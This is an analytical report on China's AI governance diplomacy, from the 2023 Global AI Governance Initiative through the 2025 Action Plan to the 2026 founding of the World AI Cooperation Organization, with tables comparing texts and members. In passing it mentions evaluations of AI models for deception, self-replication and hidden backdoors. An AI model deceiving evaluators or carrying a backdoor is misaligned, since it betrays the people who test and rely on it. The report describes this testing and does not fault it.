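# China's Global AI Governance Initiative and Beijing's outreach to Europe on AI

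## The 2023 Initiative and the 2024 Shanghai Declaration

The Global AI Governance Initiative is China's official statement of principles on how states should develop and regulate artificial intelligence. President Xi Jinping announced it in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. China has added to it every year since. The Shanghai Declaration followed in July 2024 and a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Many of the ideas and much of the wording in the later texts come from the Initiative.

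By the time Xi spoke, the United States had spent a year restricting China's access to AI hardware. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department limited sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it tightened these export controls on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi's speech. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, was drafting principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers without China, and published both on 30 October. Britain, however, invited China to its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, as the newsletter Geopolitechs notes. China attended on 1 and 2 November and signed the summit's declaration alongside the United States and the European Union.

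Before the AI Initiative, Xi had launched a Global Development Initiative in 2021, a Global Security Initiative in 2022 and a Global Civilization Initiative in 2023. All three were broad statements of principle, none backed by a treaty. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) presents the AI Initiative as part of the effort to advance them.

### What the Initiative asks, and of whom

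China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the text as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). It fills about two pages and has no legal force. China issued it alone, and no other state signed it or voted on it. Five days after the speech, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, asked the Secretary-General to circulate it as a General Assembly document (*Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). This put it in front of other governments without committing them to anything. The wording is soft throughout, with phrases such as "we should", "we call on", "we oppose" and "we support". Since no provision binds China, it is more useful to compare how much China would have to change if other governments held it to the words. The provisions differ quite a lot in this respect.

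The opening calls on countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security", which means that governments worried mainly about the dangers of AI should give economic growth as much attention. Chinese leaders already describe their own policy in these terms, so this requires no change from Beijing. "Security" is also meant broadly. It appears alongside a vision of "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", the stock phrase of Xi's Global Security Initiative, which is about relations between states far more than the behaviour of AI models.

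The sovereignty provision is stronger. Under it, anyone who provides AI products or services to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and obey its laws. This applies to Chinese exporters too, so a government that bought a Chinese system could cite the provision to Beijing, although there is no complaints procedure. The same paragraph opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". "Social order" is broad enough to cover foreign interference in an election, and a nervous government could stretch it to cover a foreign chatbot that tells users how to organise a strike.

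The 2023 Initiative also states that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". The words "social system" probably matter most to Beijing, since they give a one-party state the same claim to the technology as a democracy. The Initiative calls for making AI technologies "available to the public under open-source terms", so that anyone may use and modify them. Read literally, this applies to Chinese developers as much as American ones, but China does not promise that any Chinese developer will publish its systems.

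The next passage is aimed at Washington, though it names no country. China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI, and it opposes disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". To comply, the United States would have to drop its chip controls, and its allies would have to stop joining them. On a strict reading, China would also have to give up the export licensing it imposed in August 2023 on gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. Both governments defend their controls on national security grounds, and the text gives no criteria for distinguishing legitimate controls from coercive ones.

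The Initiative's safety provisions would be familiar to Western regulators. It calls on states to promote a system for testing AI "based on AI risk levels", with stricter management for some categories than for others. It does not define the levels, set a threshold at which a developer must stop, or appoint anybody to run the tests. It makes "R&D entities", meaning the companies and laboratories that build AI, responsible for ensuring that AI "always remains under human control". It says all countries, "especially major countries", should be prudent and responsible with military AI, but it does not prohibit any weapon. China did follow up on testing at home. *AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that in 2024 a Chinese standards body issued the country's first AI Safety Governance Framework, with substantial treatment of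 risks from the most advanced models. The framework is evidence of domestic interest in the subject, but it gives other states no inspection rights.

The 2023 Initiative calls for developing countries to have more "representation and voice" in governing AI, and to receive help closing the gap in technology and in the capacity to regulate it. The call for help is clearly aimed at rich countries, but it begins "Efforts should be made" and doesn't specify who would pay, and China named no sum of its own.

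People often overstate the last provision, which concerns institutions. China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI", which commits it only to supporting talks. WAICO, which came later, stood outside the UN. The Initiative also calls for "consensus-based decision-making" and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". Under consensus any single participant can block a rule, so such a body would have trouble imposing anything on China or the United States.

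Chinese officials quickly began using the Initiative at home. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reported that Gao Lin of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, spoke at a standards meeting at the start of November 2023. Gao proposed using the Initiative as a guiding framework for technical standards and making it a key part of international exchanges.

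### The Shanghai Declaration

The Shanghai Declaration followed on 4 July 2024 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. It is a little unclear who issued it. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference, but Concordia AI records that Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, announced the declaration, and China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024) attributes it to "the city". The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) uses the phrases "we agree" and "we decide" but has no signatures or list of participating states. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still treats the declaration as national policy. Its web page of official positions, *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, lists it between the Initiative and the plans that followed. Without parties, the declaration cannot be a treaty and creates no legal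 obligations.

The Shanghai Declaration's five headings are the promotion of AI development, safety, the governance system, public participation and literacy, and quality of life. Cai (2024), of Fudan University in Shanghai, writes in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* that China developed the declaration to extend and implement the Initiative's principles. Most of the content supports this. Both documents include testing by risk level, human supervision and a larger voice for developing countries.

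The Declaration's additions are mostly domestic and social: attention to AI's effects on jobs, public consultation on AI decisions, AI in elderly care, and fair distribution of AI infrastructure. It supports the UN as "the main channel" for a global governance mechanism, a phrase China repeated in the 2025 Action Plan. It leaves out some of the Initiative's harder material, including the passage on military AI and the call for open-source release. In place of the Initiative's attack on exclusive groups and coercive measures, it has only a wish to "avoid technical barriers". These omissions may simply have been a courtesy to the foreign companies and officials Shanghai was hosting.

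The drafters also reworked the language on sovereignty.

| | Initiative, October 2023 | Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic principle | "respect other countries' national sovereignty" | "respect the right of all countries to independent development" |
| Local law | Suppliers should "strictly abide by their laws" | Suppliers should follow the laws of the receiving country and "applicable international law" |
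| What outsiders must leave alone or respect | "internal affairs, social systems and social order" | "economic and social systems, religious and cultural traditions and values" |
| Manipulation of public opinion | In the same paragraph as sovereignty, as something done to other states | In the part on safety, subject to "international and domestic legal frameworks" |

The Declaration does not use the word "sovereignty", but it keeps the idea and in one respect extends it, because a supplier must now respect a country's values and traditions as well as its laws. Traditions are much harder for a company to look up than laws, and in practice the government of the day would define them. The reference to international law works against sovereignty, since many states have signed human rights treaties that limit what their own laws may do.

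### Into the United Nations

On 1 July 2024, three days before the Shanghai conference opened, China had its first success in turning these ideas into a UN text. In *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), the UN General Assembly resolved to narrow the AI divide between and within countries. Capacity-building covers the training, equipment, infrastructure and advice that help a country use and govern AI itself. The Assembly encouraged richer states to offer training, joint laboratories and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms".

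The United Nations' record of the draft resolution (2024) lists 28 sponsors on 25 June, among them China, Zambia, Indonesia, Nigeria, Iran and Cuba, and no member of the G7 or the EU. Another 115 countries had joined by the time the General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The 143 sponsors included the United States and every EU state except Lithuania and Portugal, but not India. The resolution is not binding, and neither is the American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that the Assembly had adopted on 21 March with China among its 123 co-sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

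The wording reflects concessions made to win that support. The word "sovereignty" is absent here too, and governments' freedom of choice appears in milder form, as respect for each country's "national needs, policies and priorities". The resolution repeatedly mentions human rights, a term found in neither the Initiative nor the Declaration, beginning with a reference to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in its first paragraph. The Initiative condemns unilateral coercive measures, whereas the Assembly notes with concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" could hinder AI development. Washington could accept that sentence because it denies that its controls are inconsistent with international law. The resolution leaves out military uses. Its most definite instruction was for the Secretary-General to report, "within existing resources", on developing countries' difficulties.

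The resolution still gave China wording it could use, calling for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. On the day of adoption, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters that American restrictions did not foster such an environment. He was referring to a US Treasury proposal of 21 June to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chips, as ABC News reported. In the same appearance, he thanked the United States for its positive role in the negotiations.

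On 25 September, at a meeting in New York that China and Zambia hosted, foreign minister Wang Yi announced an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan with five goals and ten Chinese actions (Wang (2024), *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*). Eight of the ten actions begin "China is ready", in the full text that a law professor's blog reprints (lcbackerblog's *AI Within the Cognitive Cage of the "Official" (士)* (2025)). In these, China offers, among other things, to build infrastructure and joint laboratories, cooperate on models for farming and health care, and help develop data in more languages. The government does say that it "will" hold training programmes for developing countries, but it attaches a number and a date to only one promise, ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. That commitment is small, but it is the first in this sequence of announcements that an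 outsider could check. A first workshop had already taken place in Shanghai, with nearly 40 countries present by Wang's account.

The blog's own commentary is hostile to the plan, arguing that its call for "North-South, South-South and triangular cooperation" is designed to exclude cooperation among rich countries and put China at the centre. That phrase is weak evidence, because it also appears in the resolution that the United States and 25 EU members co-sponsored. The plan's list of actions is better evidence, because China is a party to every one.

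Wang also proposed a Group of Friends, the UN's name for an informal circle of states with a shared interest. According to the UN's record, it first met on 3 December 2024, with China and Zambia as co-chairs. More than 80 countries sent representatives, and China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation* lists the United States, France and the United Kingdom among them. Attending a first meeting doesn't show that a government shares China's views. But Fu presented the Initiative as the foundation for the group's work, according to Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends*, so a text that no other state had signed became a reference point inside a UN forum.

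### Sovereignty for whom?

Critics think China's emphasis on sovereignty has a purpose beyond respect between states. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that Beijing sees AI governance as a way to entrench state control and wants international norms to match its own. The precedent is the internet, where few countries at first copied China's system for blocking foreign websites. Iran and Russia now use shutdowns, content blocking and surveillance, as do democracies such as India and Indonesia. Basu concedes that domestic politics explains most of these controls. Critics worry that Chinese diplomacy makes them respectable while Chinese exports supply the equipment, and that a Chinese company's language model might censor material on topics such as the right to protest wherever a customer runs it.

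Part of the essay's UN evidence is wrong. Basu says the 2024 resolution connects AI with national sovereignty, but the word "sovereignty" does not appear in it. He also credits the Group of Friends with tabling the resolution, although the group was formed five months later. The essay's argument is stronger against the Initiative itself, which gives the right to be left alone to the state, lists "social order" among the things to protect, and sets no minimum of free expression that local law must respect.

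China replies that each country has the right to choose its own path, and that the critics are passing off their preferences as universal rules. Wang told the UN meeting that judgments "based solely on one's own values" would only create division. The Declaration encourages every country to write AI laws "based on their own national conditions". CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* reports that China's July 2026 action plan on AI ethics again asks for approaches suited to each country.

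This reply has some merit. The EU also expects foreign companies to obey its AI law when they sell in Europe, and few people call that authoritarian. Many developing countries have long lived under rules that others wrote for them. But the reply addresses foreign interference, while Basu's complaint is about what a government may do to its own citizens. A right that belongs to states does not help a person whose government bars a chatbot from discussing an election.

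The principle also applies to Chinese suppliers, though neither side says much about this. If suppliers must respect the laws and values of the country that receives their product, a Chinese model that applies Chinese censorship in a country with strong free speech protections breaks China's own rule.

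## The 2025 Action Plan and the proposal for a world organisation

Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference again on 26 July 2025, this time proposing a new international organisation on AI. He said that a few countries and companies held the key resources, and that "technological monopoly, controls and restrictions" would make AI an "exclusive game" for them, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the South African news site TechCentral. The Cyprus Mail's *China's Premier Li proposes global AI cooperation organisation* (2025) reports that he also complained of too few AI chips and of limits on exchanges of talent. He named no country, but Washington was restricting China's access to chips. The complaint about concentration is more awkward for Beijing, because China was plainly one of those few countries. The Chinese company DeepSeek had startled financial markets with a powerful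 model that January.

Li called global governance "still fragmented" and asked for a framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible". The description was fair, since the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the G20 had all proposed frameworks or strategies for AI, though a new organisation would add another body. He spoke only briefly about dangers. *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (Cao, 2025) mentions false statements by AI models, deepfakes and the spread of AI. Concordia AI, whose staff attended the speech, reports in its *Special Edition* that Li went further into some of these topics, but the government did not publish the full text.

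### Two action plans in one week

The conference released the Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. Three days earlier, the White House had published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Despite the similar titles, the American plan is a list of recommended actions for federal departments, most with a lead agency, in pursuit of "global dominance", while the Chinese plan addresses "all parties" and gives no Chinese ministry a task. The American text is more specific almost throughout, partly because a government can give orders to its own staff.

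The American and Chinese plans differ most on exports. Washington would sell complete packages of chips, models, software and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". It would also tighten its chip controls, explore location checks on advanced chips, and threaten tariffs against allies that sell China products that American firms may not. China asks countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", but it offers an open flow only of "non-sensitive technology resources", and each government can decide what is sensitive. That wording would let China keep its own export controls.

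The United States and China agree more on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The White House sees "geostrategic value" in them and hopes for leading ones "founded on American values", but leaves developers to decide whether to release them. China's plan calls for cross-border open-source communities and presents open models as a shared resource, although Chinese companies also gain when foreign developers build on their work.

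The American plan is more explicit than China's about safety risks. It lists cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it has the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test the most advanced models with their developers. Some of this testing is aimed at China, including checks of Chinese models for hidden backdoors and Communist Party talking points. China's plan mentions no catastrophic danger, but it proposes that countries cooperate on testing. Both plans call for research into interpretability, the study of why a model produces the output it does. This looks like the easiest safety topic for the two governments to discuss.

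The American plan has a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies, while the Chinese one supports the UN as the main channel. Several experts compared the two in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*. Kenton Thibaut thought that Washington treated partners largely as customers or obstacles, and that staff cuts at the State Department would hamper US diplomacy. Iria Puyosa expected developing countries to find China's text more attractive, but noted that African and Latin American digital rights groups fear surveillance under Chinese-influenced data rules. In *China issues action plan for global AI governance*, a report for the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, Zhang and Chen (2025) quote an unnamed Chinese expert who rejects talk of two camps but calls the race a "contest of visions".

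### The thirteen points

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the official English text as *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). None of its points has a deadline, and the only year in the text is in the name of the UN's 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development.

| Group | Point | Most specific step | Who would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| General aims | 1. Opportunities of AI | None | All stakeholders |
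| | 2. Innovation | International platforms for scientific cooperation | Unspecified |
| | 3. Use in industry | Exchange of good practice | Unspecified |
| | 13. Inclusive governance | Exchanges among companies and researchers | AI companies, think tanks, forums |
| Infrastructure and data | 4. Digital infrastructure | Common standards for computing power | Unspecified |
| | 6. Data | Exploring a global platform for data sharing | Unspecified |
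| | 7. Energy and environment | Standards for AI's energy and water use | Unspecified |
| | 9. Public services | Regular safety assessments of AI in public services | Public bodies |
| Open source | 5. Open ecosystem | Safety guidelines for open-source communities | Governments, industry, academia |
| Standards | 8. Standards and norms | Faster writing and revision of standards | The standards bodies ITU, ISO and IEC, and industry |
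| Safety | 10. AI safety | A system for risk testing and evaluation | Unspecified |
| Capacity-building | 11. Global Digital Compact | Early start for two UN bodies | UN members |
| | 12. Help for developing countries | Joint laboratories, training, mutual recognition of safety assessments | "Leading countries in AI" |

Point 11 comes closest to a real commitment. It supports an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which UN members had already agreed to in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The General Assembly established them in August 2025. Point 12 has the most useful list of actions, but it only "encourages" the "leading countries", obviously including China, to take them. The plan contains nothing as easy to check as the ten workshops Wang Yi promised in 2024.

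The points on infrastructure and data are mostly aims. Point 6 includes the aim of a "lawful, orderly and free flow of data", where the words "lawful" and "orderly" leave plenty of room for restrictions. In Puyosa's view, references to safe data flows in Chinese policy often indicate a wish to keep data under state control.

The plan is less combative than the 2023 Initiative. It omits the Initiative's attack on exclusive groups and coercive measures, and its passage on military AI. The Initiative demanded that AI always remain under human control, but the plan mentions only "controllability", although Li made the fuller demand in his speech. The term "national sovereignty", which the Shanghai Declaration avoided, returns in the preamble and point 11. The plan adds references to energy use, public services and named standards bodies. It also replaces the Initiative's general support for talks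 on a UN institution with references to two specific UN bodies.

Concordia AI doubted that much would follow, since the plan was issued in the conference's name and no government body was responsible for carrying it out. The government partly addressed this concern a year later. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, and other departments issued a plan on 17 July 2026 for international AI cooperation in eight areas, including data, computing power and open source.

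### What the safety provisions would involve

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which helps explain why point 10 puts the protection of personal data next to research on interpretability. The point calls for "timely risk assessment" of AI, followed by targeted measures. It does not specify which systems need an assessment, whether this should happen before release, or what result would keep a model off the market.

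The plan proposes a testing system with stricter management for riskier categories, but it is unclear whether the system would be national or international. Point 12 adds platforms for "mutual recognition" of safety assessments, under which a model that passed an assessment in one country would not have to repeat it in another. A poor country could then avoid the cost of building its own laboratory, but it would depend on a foreign laboratory's standards for what is dangerous, and Chinese evaluations also cover outputs that the government considers harmful to the national image.

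Mutual recognition also requires countries to agree on methods. SESEC reports that Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee writing standards for the EU's AI law, addressed this at a standards forum during the conference. He explained that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does not directly suit EU compliance because its risk model differs from Europe's. If an existing ISO standard doesn't transfer, a Chinese safety certificate would be even harder for Europe to recognise.

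The plan covers information sharing and emergency response in half a sentence. It does not define a reportable incident, list contacts or include any protection for secrets. A working system would need all three, the last because a detailed report of a flaw could also help an attacker exploit it. Concordia AI still reads the plan as strong support for joint testing and emergency protocols. Some of the missing detail may come from outside government. Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Tsinghua University centres and two Oxford groups held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination on the sidelines of the conference.

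### The China AI Safety and Development Association

A foreign government that wanted to discuss these proposals would probably start with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which made its debut at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its backers call it China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others have set up. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie study that draws on dozens of interviews, is the most thorough account of the association.

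CnAISDA is a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and state research centres, and its main job is to represent China abroad. It appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Britain, by contrast, created a new government organisation with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff, which tests companies' models itself. The Chinese design spared the government from choosing between rival institutions and put no new obligations on Chinese developers.

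The members do have technical ability. Around the time of the 2025 conference, Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of 18 leading models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an update by the Carnegie authors, notes that the laboratory used testing software from the British institute, so joint work is at least technically plausible. Cooperation with the United States is harder. In March 2025 Washington put one member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on its Entity List, which restricts technology transfers but not discussions.

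CnAISDA's launch document proposed "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. Singer and colleagues suggested that the July conference would be an early test of the association's influence, and the result was mixed. CnAISDA ran the conference's first plenary session on safety, where an official of the National Development and Reform Commission publicly confirmed that the association had government support, but the Action Plan did not include the thresholds. The session also produced an updated set of voluntary company commitments, which leave the "frontier" risks undefined. Concordia AI counts five new signatories, while AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek was missing from this second round.

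In July 2026, CnAISDA was still mainly a forum for dialogue. At that month's World AI Conference, it held a closed-door meeting on safety evaluation and the mutual recognition of standards, with more than 70 participants, including members of British, Dutch, American and Indian delegations. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, lists eight founding institutions and describes the association as "representing China", but mentions no power to inspect a model or delay its release. Foreigners can use CnAISDA to compare methods with capable Chinese scientists, but they would need a ministry to make any result binding.

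### Gathering support for a new organisation

Neither the plan nor Li's speech explained how the proposed organisation would work. Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025), quoting unnamed sources, listed its purposes as cooperation on innovation, help for the Global South, and closer alignment of countries' "development strategies, governance rules and technical standards". It was eventually meant to produce a global governance framework and international standards. The headquarters would "tentatively" be in Shanghai. At a meeting with more than 30 countries and international organisations, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu invited governments to help with the initial design.

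Xinhua's account connects the organisation to the UN only through the 2030 Agenda, which it would help to implement. It does not describe a UN agency or any duty to report to the General Assembly. This is hard to reconcile with point 11 of the Action Plan, because a body that writes global rules and standards would overlap with the UN's new Dialogue. Beijing could reply that a separate body can deliver training and equipment while the UN handles the politics, but Xinhua also listed rules and standards among the organisation's tasks. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that WAICO, the resulting body, operates outside the UN system. Its agreement does, however, invoke the purposes of the UN Charter.

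The first large group China addressed after July was the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security and economic group that includes Russia, Iran, Pakistan and Central Asian states. Its leaders issued a declaration on AI in Tianjin on 1 September 2025, translated in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. They backed the UN's "central role" and welcomed China's capacity-building work, but did not mention the proposed world organisation. They promised to coordinate "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards", almost exactly Xinhua's wording, so China had at least won agreement to the proposed organisation's agenda. The declaration lists nine countries but not India, a member since 2017.

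Xi took up the proposal himself on 1 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, South Korea. He told the leaders that the organisation would provide the world with "public goods on AI", according to *President Xi Jinping Continues to Attend the 32nd APEC Economic Leaders' Meeting* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. APEC's members include the United States, Japan and Australia, so the audience was much less friendly than the one in Tianjin. The leaders adopted an APEC AI Initiative, but the ministry reports no endorsement of Xi's organisation. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) claims a "positive response from the international community" but names no government that responded positively. The center, which was launched at the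 2025 Shanghai conference, published it in June 2026, when China was still inviting countries to join.

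## The founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2026 and its appeal to developing countries

China and 28 governments it had invited signed the Agreement on the Establishment of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's World AI Conference opened. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China. Pakistan and Laos also sent their foreign ministers, Kazakhstan sent its minister for AI, and Russia sent a deputy chief of the president's staff, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended but did not sign.

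### What the countries signed

The agreement establishes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization", which makes it more than a conference or an informal circle like the Group of Friends at the UN. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes a Council of members that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Any state may join. The Council can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, and it can set up working groups.

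SESEC lists three work priorities for WAICO. The first is capacity-building, through training, joint research, technical cooperation and policy exchanges. The second is to match countries that need AI systems with suppliers, and to encourage members to build open-source software together. The third is to help the UN "in playing a better role", partly by carrying out the Global Digital Compact.

WAICO's matching role is unusual for a governance body because it is close to trade promotion. This isn't improper, and a health ministry with no AI specialists might well want help finding a supplier. But China is by far the largest AI producer among the members, so Chinese companies would probably get most of the business.

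The RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states, gives a more technical list of functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), including harmonising technical standards and making different countries' systems work together. These could matter more than the broad aims, because a standard affects which products a country can easily buy later. None of the three accounts mentions a power to inspect a model, delay its release or penalise a member.

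They also leave out how the Council votes, who pays and how many ratifications bring the agreement into force. The voting rule and the funding will largely determine how much control China has. If the Council works by consensus, Lesotho could block a Chinese proposal. If it votes by majority, China would need to win over about half the members, which is easier for a country that also offers them training and equipment. If Beijing paid most of the budget, it would have influence under either rule.

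On 6 November, the standing committee of China's legislature ratified the signed agreement establishing WAICO, according to Beijing Daily's *Decision on Ratifying the Agreement on the Establishment of the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China was the first to do so, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters three days later (Cao and Sun, 2026, *Foreign Ministry: More Countries Are Welcome to Join the World AI Cooperation Organization*). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and will notify the Chinese government, Kazakov (2026) reports in *Agreement on Creating a World AI Cooperation Organization Accepted*. The notification suggests that Beijing keeps the official record of who has joined. In November, Guo was still describing WAICO as an organisation in preparation.

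### Who joined, and who stayed away

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, and the other six signed through their diplomats in China, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The table follows SESEC's grouping, which counts Russia as Asian.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July | Total |
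|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 16 |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |
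| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia | 3 |
| All | 29 | 8 | 37 |

By 9 November, Guo put the number of founding members at 38, though he did not name the newest. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. China, Russia and Brazil account for much of that share.

The list of 37 countries includes no G7 or EU members. The gaps among developing countries are more significant, because WAICO is meant for them. India, Nigeria, Egypt and Mexico are missing, though Nigeria was one of the 28 early sponsors of China's 2024 UN resolution on capacity-building and so is evidently interested in the subject. Thailand is also absent, although its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke at the Shanghai conference and welcomed Chinese help against online fraud, according to Caixin Global.

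The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation was the most reliable source of members. All nine countries behind its 2025 declaration on AI have signed.

### Xi's offer

Xi Jinping opened the conference on 17 July and called WAICO a response to the "call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Caixin Global reports three promises from the speech. China will provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. It will set up AI application centres with six regional or political groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). It will also deploy Mazu, an AI early-warning system for dangerous weather, in 30 countries.

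These pledges are easier to check than most of what China had promised since 2023. The only numbered pledge in the 2024 capacity-building plan was for ten workshops and seminars. Five thousand places is a good deal more, but it comes to only 1,000 a year, or seven or eight for each of the 134 countries in the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. A small country could gain a lot from eight well-trained officials, but much less if they had only attended a two-week seminar. Caixin Global does not give the length of the courses.

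Mazu may be the most useful of the three to ordinary people, since flood warnings help even in a country with no AI industry. Its value will depend on factors outside China's control, such as whether warnings reach villages and whether people there trust them.

Xi offered the training places to developing countries in general, and the centres to groupings that include many countries outside WAICO. Egypt, for instance, belongs to both the African Union and the Arab League. A government could therefore take up much of the Chinese offer without joining WAICO. Membership adds a seat on the Council and probably some goodwill in Beijing.

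Member governments came to Shanghai with requests. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for practical results, including wider access to advanced models and computing power. Xi's promises, as Caixin Global reports them, do not include computing power. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a WAICO office for Central Asia and proposed a "digital bridge" with China under the Belt and Road. He also wanted AI governance to cover the whole supply chain, from semiconductors to ethics, and told the conference that WAICO could become a leading international institution on AI. That would benefit Kazakhstan, especially if it hosted an office.

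### Open-weight models as diplomacy

China's most attractive offer to developing countries may be its companies' open AI models. The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, at about the time of the WAICO signing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* carries headlines about the two events next to each other. Chatham House, a think tank in London, links WAICO's appeal to Chinese models like K3.

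Open-weight models appeal to developing countries because they give governments more control. When a ministry uses a closed American model, its questions go to servers run by an American company, which can raise its prices or end the service. With an open-weight model, the ministry can run its own copy, train it further on a local language and keep its data at home. The copy keeps working even if relations with the country that produced it sour. That control fits well with the idea of sovereignty in China's texts, and Beijing gets the credit without paying for the model. Guterres praised China's open-source work at the conference as valuable for the world.

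Even if engineers compress Kimi K3 to half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes. Just loading it would require 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and serving a whole government would take many more. Most universities in Lesotho or Togo could not afford the chips. They would have to use a smaller model or pay a company to host the large one, which would again mean sending it their data. Hun Manet's request for computing power was therefore sensible. American companies also design the leading chips, and Washington does not allow their sale to some WAICO members, including Russia and Iran.

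Open models are a weak reason to join WAICO, because anyone can download them without joining. Companies outside China also release them, including the American company Thinking Machines, which has reportedly launched its first open-weight model. Chinese models probably do more to explain why many governments think well of China on AI than why 37 of them signed the treaty.

### The draft export controls

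In October 2026, three months after Xi's speech, China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describe the draft. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse.

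The effect on developing countries would depend on how they get their AI.

| How a foreign government uses Chinese AI | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| A model or method already public through an open-source release or a paper | Exempt |
| A new open-source export of a listed technology | Simplified licensing |
| A restricted model that a Chinese company deploys abroad | Covered by the controls |
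| A Chinese model reached through a website, app or programming interface | Not covered |

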